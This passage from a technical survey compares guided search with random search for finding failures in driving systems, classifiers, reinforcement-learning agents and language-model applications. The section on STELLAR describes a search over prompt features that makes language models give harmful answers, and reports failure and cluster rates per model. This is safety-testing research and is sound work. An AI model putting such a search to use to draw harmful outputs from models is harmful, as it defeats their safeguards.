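DreamTest also needs computing time to train its world models. One model takes about 20 minutes for parking or the humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar. Training an ensemble of ten, one after another, therefore takes over three hours for parking or the humanoid and about ten hours for DonkeyCar. A DonkeyCar run with ranking takes up to half an hour, including its 50 simulations. In the ten and a half hours needed for training and one run, about 1,050 random tests could be run. They would find about 134 failures at the logged failure rate, or about 10 if only 1% of tests fail, compared with DreamTest's 12.

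At the 1% rate, DreamTest is slightly ahead after one run, but at the logged rate the developer would have to reuse the ensemble for more than 20 runs to make up for the training time, and each run would have to keep finding new failures. If the tests need a physical robot or a human supervisor, ten hours of computing may cost much less than a thousand extra tests.

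## What makes guided search pay, and what makes random search enough

The experiments described so far give conflicting results on whether guided search beats random search, but they also differ in their inputs, failure rates, budgets and measures. The table below compares the main ones. It includes two 2026 studies whose inputs take a few fixed levels or categories instead of continuous values. *TESTNAV*, released in August 2026, searches for damaging combinations of distortions, such as blur and noise. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tests applications built on large language models by searching for prompt features, such as topic and politeness, that lead to a bad answer.

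A dash means no comparable figure is available. For the driving system TransFuser, the table uses the 2024 rerun because the original study did not detect failures the same way for every method.

| System under test | Inputs | Failure rate | Budget | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valet parking, 2024 | 3 | 0.4% to 3.6% | 2,000 tests | Number of failures (single runs) | NSGA-II ahead |
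| Valet parking, 2024 | 3 | 0.4% to 3.6% | 2,000 tests | Coverage (CID) | Random search ahead, less clearly at 0.4% |
| Digit classifier, 2024 | 3 | 18% to 27% | 1,000 tests | Coverage (CID) | Random search ahead |
| PeVi pedestrian warnings, 2016 | 5 | — | 150 minutes, about 75 tests | Hypervolume | NSGA-II with surrogates ahead |
| Apollo with a pedestrian, 2021 | — | — | 200 tests | Number of failures | Genetic algorithm ahead |
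| Pylot, 2022 | — | — | 2 hours, about 12 to 24 tests | Requirements violated | SAMOTA ahead, optimisers without surrogates level |
| Lane keeping, 2021 | Varies | — | 5 hours | Number of failures | Random generator third of five |
| TransFuser, 2024 | Up to 2,500 actions | — | 4 hours, about 48 tests | Requirements violated | MORLOT and random search level |
| TransFuser, 2024 | Up to 2,500 actions | About 2% or less on two routes, 23% on the third | 4 hours, about 48 tests | Collisions with the other car | DQN ahead on two routes, random search on the third |
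| Lunar Lander agent, 2024 | 2 | 0.5% | 5,000 tests | Number of failures | Level |
| BipedalWalker agent, 2026 | — | 1.6% | 12 hours | Number of crashes | MDPFuzz ahead, random search second of six |
| BipedalWalker agent, 2026 | — | 1.6% | 12 hours | Kinds of behaviour in crashes | Random search ahead of MDPFuzz |
| Parking agent, 2026 | — | 1.4% | 50 tests | Novel failures | DreamTest ahead, if its training data cost nothing |
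| Image classifier with distortions, 2026 | 4 | 2.1% of combinations are on the front | All 1,296 combinations | Speed of finding the Pareto front | NSGA-II ahead |
| Six language models, 2026 | 8 | — | 2 hours | Number of failures | NSGA-II ahead on all six |
| Six language models, 2026 | 8 | — | 2 hours | Clusters of failures reached | Random search ahead on four, level on one |

Guided methods usually find more failures than random search, but random search leads more often when the measure is how widely the failures are spread. The failure rate *p* and the number of tests *n* matter mainly through their product, *np*, which is the number of failures random search is expected to find. This expected number was 72 for valet parking under the loose oracle and between 181 and 266 for the digits, enough for random search to cover the failure region well. For the parking agent it was only 0.7.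 With one failure or none, random search cannot cover the region, so a guided method can win on any measure.

### Failure rate and the number of inputs

Suppose the failure region is a box that spans a share *s* of each input's range. With *n* inputs, the failure rate is:

*p* = *s*<sup>*n*</sup>

A box that spans 33% of each input's range fills 3.6% of a three-input search space, the same share as in the parking study under the loose oracle. The share shrinks quickly as inputs are added.

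| | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 3.6% | 0.39% | 0.0015% |
| Random tests per failure | 28 | 256 | About 65,000 |
| Time per failure at ten seconds a test | 5 minutes | 43 minutes | 7.6 days |
| Chance of any failure in 2,000 tests | Practically 100% | 99.96% | 3% |

An extra input lowers the failure rate only if failures depend on it. If the seven added inputs have no effect on the car, the failure region spans their whole ranges and the rate stays at 3.6%. Failures become rarer as more inputs must take particular values at the same time, so the total number of inputs is a poor predictor of how well random search will do. Mazouni and Gotlieb's tests of a driving agent had 406 input variables, and random testing still found failures.

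The size of the target matters too. Feldt and Poulding (2015), in *Broadening the Search in Search-Based Software Testing*, gave random search and five optimisers 2,000 evaluations each on six problems with 8 to 492 variables. The variables controlled programs that generate test data, such as arithmetic expressions and XML documents, and the goal was to generate data of a given length. Averaged over the six problems, random search missed the target length by 47%, the best optimiser by 30% and the worst by 64%. Without any search, the generators missed by 165%. Random search ranked fourth of the six methods.

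Random search did worse at hitting the length exactly. The right length appeared in 1.8% of its data, compared with 5.5% for the optimiser with the best average rank and 8.5% for another optimiser. Feldt and Poulding suggest that random search can find solutions near the goal but cannot refine them. A loose goal may therefore suit random search even with hundreds of variables, while a precise one favours a method that can make small improvements. They ran every optimiser with its default settings, so tuning might have widened the gap.

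### Sloped, flat and misleading fitness functions

Random search needs about 65,000 tests per failure in the ten-input example. Whether guidance can reduce that number depends on the *fitness landscape*, which is how fitness changes as the inputs change. A simple guided search redraws one input at a time and keeps the new value unless fitness gets worse.

A *sloped* fitness function gives better scores as the test moves towards the failure region. Suppose it measures the total distance from the ten inputs to the ranges in which the system fails. Each redraw has a 33% chance of putting an input in its failing range, and the search then keeps it there. On average, the search needs fewer than 70 tests to get all ten inputs into their failing ranges. This example favours guided search because each input can improve on its own, unlike the inputs behind a near miss between a car and a pedestrian.

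With a *flat* fitness function, all passing tests score the same, so the search accepts every change and moves at random. It needs at least as many tests as random search to find a failure, because each new test shares nine of its ten values with the previous one and is less likely to reach a new part of the input space.

A *misleading* fitness function gives better scores to inputs farther from the failures. Suppose the system fails only when one input is between 0.6 and 0.93, but fitness improves as that input approaches zero. Once the search accepts a value below 0.6, it rejects every value in the failing range, so it never finds a failure. Random search would still find one after about 65,000 tests.

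The experiments already described include all three kinds. The distance from the lane centre gives a road generator a slope to follow, at least until the road becomes invalid. MORLOT's reward for making the car run a red light was flat. The reward for bringing two cars closer together helped the DQN on two routes and misled it on the third.

A tester can measure flatness by making small random changes to a test, one after another, and counting how many it takes to change the fitness. *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation* (2025) examined landscapes for conventional software, where the goal is to execute each branch of a program. The landscapes were mostly flat, more so for tests of whole systems than for tests of small units, and the flat areas made the search less effective. Yes-or-no conditions in the code are one cause, and only random mutations can get past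 some of them. Driving simulators produce distances and speeds, which should give smoother landscapes, so tests of driving systems may not face the same degree of flatness.

Engineers can sometimes add a slope themselves. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, tested models of control systems, including a car's automatic transmission. One requirement was that the car stay below 120 miles per hour for the first 20 seconds. A program can derive a fitness function from this requirement, such as how far the speed stays below the limit. An engineer who knows that heavy throttle and light braking make a car fast can write another:

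*f*<sub>*m*</sub> = average braking − average throttle

The search minimises a weighted average of the automatic and manual functions. On 39 combinations of requirements and input assumptions, two versions of this method found 7.9% and 11.9% more failures than the automatic function alone, and 8.1% and 12.1% more than the manual function alone. Formica and colleagues warn that a manual function reflects its writer's biases and may concentrate the search where there are no failures. The braking formula would do this if a fault that appeared only under heavy braking made the car exceed the limit.

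### When the Pareto front is the target

Unlike the parking study, *TESTNAV* measures how well a search finds the Pareto front. It applies four distortions to a model's test data, each at one of six levels (including none), which gives 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296 combinations. For images, the distortions are speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation. Each combination gets one score for the drop in the model's performance and another for *fidelity*, which is how closely the distorted data resemble the originals. The front consists of the best trade-offs between the two. Failures on the front are useful to study because heavy distortion would make almost any model fail.

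The researchers ran all 1,296 combinations to find the true front. They measured each method's *recall*, the share of the front it had found after trying *u* different combinations, and scored the method by its average recall over every *u* from 1 to 1,296. Random search tried every combination once in random order, so its recall after *u* combinations should average *u*/1,296 and its score should be close to 0.5. A method that tried all the front's combinations first would score about 0.99.

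The table gives the scores for four tasks, each with two measures of fidelity. The *greedy search* moves to the best neighbouring combination and restarts when it gets stuck. The greedy search and the genetic algorithm both use the lower of the two scores as their single fitness value.

| Task and fidelity measure | Combinations on the front | NSGA-II | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | Random search |
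|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SSIM | 27 | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Images, KID | 27 | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Paraphrases, chrF | 13 | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| Paraphrases, BERT-F1 | 12 | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval code, chrF | 20 | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| HumanEval code, BERT-F1 | 17 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| MBPP code, chrF | 24 | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
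| MBPP code, BERT-F1 | 30 | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

NSGA-II beat random search every time. It also beat the other two optimisers on three of the four broadest fronts, but a simpler optimiser beat it on all four fronts with 20 combinations or fewer. The researchers conclude that Pareto search helps when the front is broad. In the last row, however, the greedy search won on the broadest front.

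Pareto search has two advantages when the target is the Pareto front. Its fitness functions define the front, so better fitness always means getting closer to it. The measure also counts each combination only once, so the search gains nothing by repeating one.

The researchers also ran the search with only one of the two objectives. Searching only for damage scored between 0.185 and 0.384, well below random search, because the search moved quickly to heavy distortions that leave little of the original. Searching only for fidelity scored between 0.612 and 0.771. The researchers say both objectives are necessary, but 0.771 is higher than any score of the full method, so the fidelity search must have beaten it in at least one case. The fidelity search ignores whether the model fails, but much of the front probably consists of light distortions, which this search reaches early.

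NSGA-II saved a modest amount of work in such a small space. It had to try 36% to 89% of the 1,296 combinations (about 460 to 1,160) to find the whole front. The researchers also chose its settings with 5,120 trial runs on the same tasks, which took little compute because they already had the result of every combination. To tune it the same way for a new model, a tester would have to run every combination first, and would then know the front without a search.

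### Searching the features of a prompt

Language-model applications take text, which has no obvious numeric variables. In *STELLAR*, Sorokin and colleagues describe each test with a list of features covering content, style and small errors such as missing words. A language model turns the list into a prompt, the system under test answers it, and a second language model judges the answer. NSGA-II then combines and changes the features of the prompts that led to the worst answers.

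Some features have an order, such as a restaurant's minimum rating, so the search can move from 4 to 4.5. Others are categories with no order, such as "hospital", "bar" and "restaurant", so fitness can't guide the search gradually towards the right one, and mutation just picks another. Guidance can still help, because selection keeps the categories shared by inputs that led to bad answers.

The safety tests used eight features to look for prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. The researchers ran each method six times on each of six models, for two hours per run. They removed prompts that were too similar to one another, so the failure counts contain fewer near-copies than those in the parking study. The guided search found significantly more failures than random search on every model. Between 27% and 80% of its prompts led to a failure, on average 2.2 times the rate of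 the best competing method.

Random search often reached more kinds of failure than guided search. The researchers grouped all the failures into clusters and measured the share of clusters each method reached.

| Model in the safety tests | Guided search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 79% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% | 89% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 86% | 91% |
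| GPT-4o | 93% | 93% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 98% | 96% |

Random search was ahead of the guided search on four of the six models, including DeepSeek-V3, which is not a small model. Sorokin and colleagues nevertheless write that random search matches the guided search only occasionally, on weaker models whose failures are easy to trigger. The guided search did lead on GPT-5-Chat, which had the fewest failures. This fits the parking study, where random search's advantage in coverage was also less certain when failures were rarer, but a two-point difference on one model is weak support for that pattern.

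The other tests used assistants that recommend places to drivers, including an industrial system from BMW. With 13 features and three hours per run, the guided search again found more failures. On one assistant running GPT-5-Chat, it reached 96% of the clusters, compared with 87% for random search. On the BMW system, it reached 99%, compared with 96%. Both methods reached every cluster in the other two comparisons.

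Brute force is a realistic alternative for the safety tests. Testing each of the 5,600 combinations of features once would take less than eight hours at the researchers' estimate of five seconds per test. This would not find every possible failure, because one combination can produce many different prompts. Testing the 11.7 million combinations for the driving assistants would take nearly two years.

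The safety tests may be biased in favour of guided search because GPT-4o-mini supplied both the fitness score and the final verdict. Its F1 score against labelled examples was 0.79, where 1 means perfect agreement, so it makes mistakes. If it wrongly calls a certain kind of answer unsafe, guided search will produce more prompts that elicit such answers, whereas random search will not.

### Overhead, tuning and waiting

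In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) calculate how much time a better method can spend choosing tests before random testing overtakes it. They divide all inputs into *k* groups so that either every input in a group reveals the same error or none reveals any. A random test takes one unit of time and may come from a group already tested. A test from their ideal systematic method takes *c* units but always comes from a new group.

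If the groups are equal in size, the systematic method has covered a share *n*/(*ck*) of the inputs after *n* units of time. Random testing has covered about 1 − *e*<sup>−*n*/*k*</sup>. Both reach a target share *x* at the same moment if:

*c* = −ln(1 − *x*) / *x*

For a target of 80%, *c* is 2, so the ideal method loses if its tests take more than twice as long as random ones. For 99%, it is 4.65. Random testing slows down near the end because most of its tests repeat groups it has already covered. For groups of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an upper limit:

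*c* ≤ 1 / (*ex* − *ex*²)

At a target of 90%, the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than about 41 milliseconds.

One proposed hybrid starts with random testing, which is efficient while most groups are new, and switches to the slower method when repeats become so common that the expected wait for a new group exceeds *c*. With 100 equal groups and *c* = 2, it switches after covering about 50.

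No optimiser matches the ideal method, because optimisers return to the same region again and again. The analysis also excludes methods that look for a single failing input. But a similar calculation works for the number of failures. Let *g* be how many times as often guided tests fail as random ones, *c* how many times as long they take, and *F* the number of random tests that would fit into the time spent on tuning and training. In the time guided search takes for *N* tests, random search can run *F* + *cN*. Guided search finds more failures only if *gN* is greater than *F* + *cN*, which means:

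*N* > *F* / (*g* − *c*)

If *g* is no larger than *c*, guided search never catches up with random search. This happened to QDFuzz on the BipedalWalker agent, where *g* was about 3.1 and *c* about 3.4. In the parking study, *c* was close to 1 because the simulator took nearly all the time, and *g* was about 6 under the loose oracle. If an engineer spent ten full searches, or 20,000 tests, on tuning and discarded the failures found, NSGA-II would need more than two further searches, or 4,000 tests, to overtake random search. Training a surrogate model adds to *F* in the same way.

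Guided search also has to wait for the results of one round before it can start the next. Random tests are independent, so a tester with 2,000 computers could run all 2,000 tests at once. NSGA-II with a population of 40 would need 50 rounds, run one after another. If a simulation takes half an hour, random search would finish in half an hour and NSGA-II in 25 hours. With 40 computers or fewer, the difference nearly disappears, though NSGA-II still has to wait for the slowest test in each round. A larger population would use more computers, but the same budget would then allow fewer rounds for improving the tests.

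### Spreading random tests evenly

Adaptive random testing may be a compromise between guided and random search. It generates several random candidates and runs the one farthest from the earlier tests. It needs no fitness function, so a flat or misleading fitness landscape can't affect it.

If the failure region is equally likely to be anywhere in the search space, even perfect spreading can only about halve the average number of tests needed to find the first failure. Suppose the region takes up a share *p* of the space. Each test has a probability *p* of hitting it, so *n* tests together have at most a probability *np*, however well they are spread. The average wait is then at least about 1/(2*p*) tests, compared with 1/*p* for random search. At a failure rate of 0.4%, spreading could reduce the average from 250 tests to about 125. In the ten-input example, the average would still be more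 than 32,000 tests.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argued that the method rarely achieves even this gain once its computing time is included. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial faults. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took far too long to be practical. With a small test set of fixed size, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely to find a failure. They also criticised earlier studies for relying on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates.

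In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) replied on behalf of a group whose version of the method had been criticised. That version needed fewer tests to find a fault but took 1.6 times as long on average. Meyer agreed that total time matters more than the number of tests, but he rejected the use of artificial faults because they tend to resemble typing mistakes rather than the errors in reasoning that cause the most interesting faults. This objection limits how far the results apply to real programs, but it does not affect the time needed to calculate distances.

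How much that overhead matters depends on how many tests there are and how long each takes. With ten candidates per test, the method calculates about 5*n*² distances over *n* tests. For a million tests of a fast program, that is five trillion. *VPP-ART* describes several ways to reduce the work, such as ignoring some of the earlier tests. For 2,000 parking simulations, the method calculates only 20 million distances, which takes a computer seconds, while the simulations take hours. Arcuri and Briand's main objection therefore hardly applies to slow simulators.

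The gain in coverage would probably also be small. In three dimensions, the average distance from a point to the nearest test is about 13% lower for a regular grid than for the same number of random tests. Adaptive random testing spreads its tests less evenly than a grid, so it should improve CID by less than that in a large failure region. The parking study did not include adaptive random testing, but its gap between random search and NSGA-II under the loose oracle was far larger than any difference that spacing tests evenly could make.
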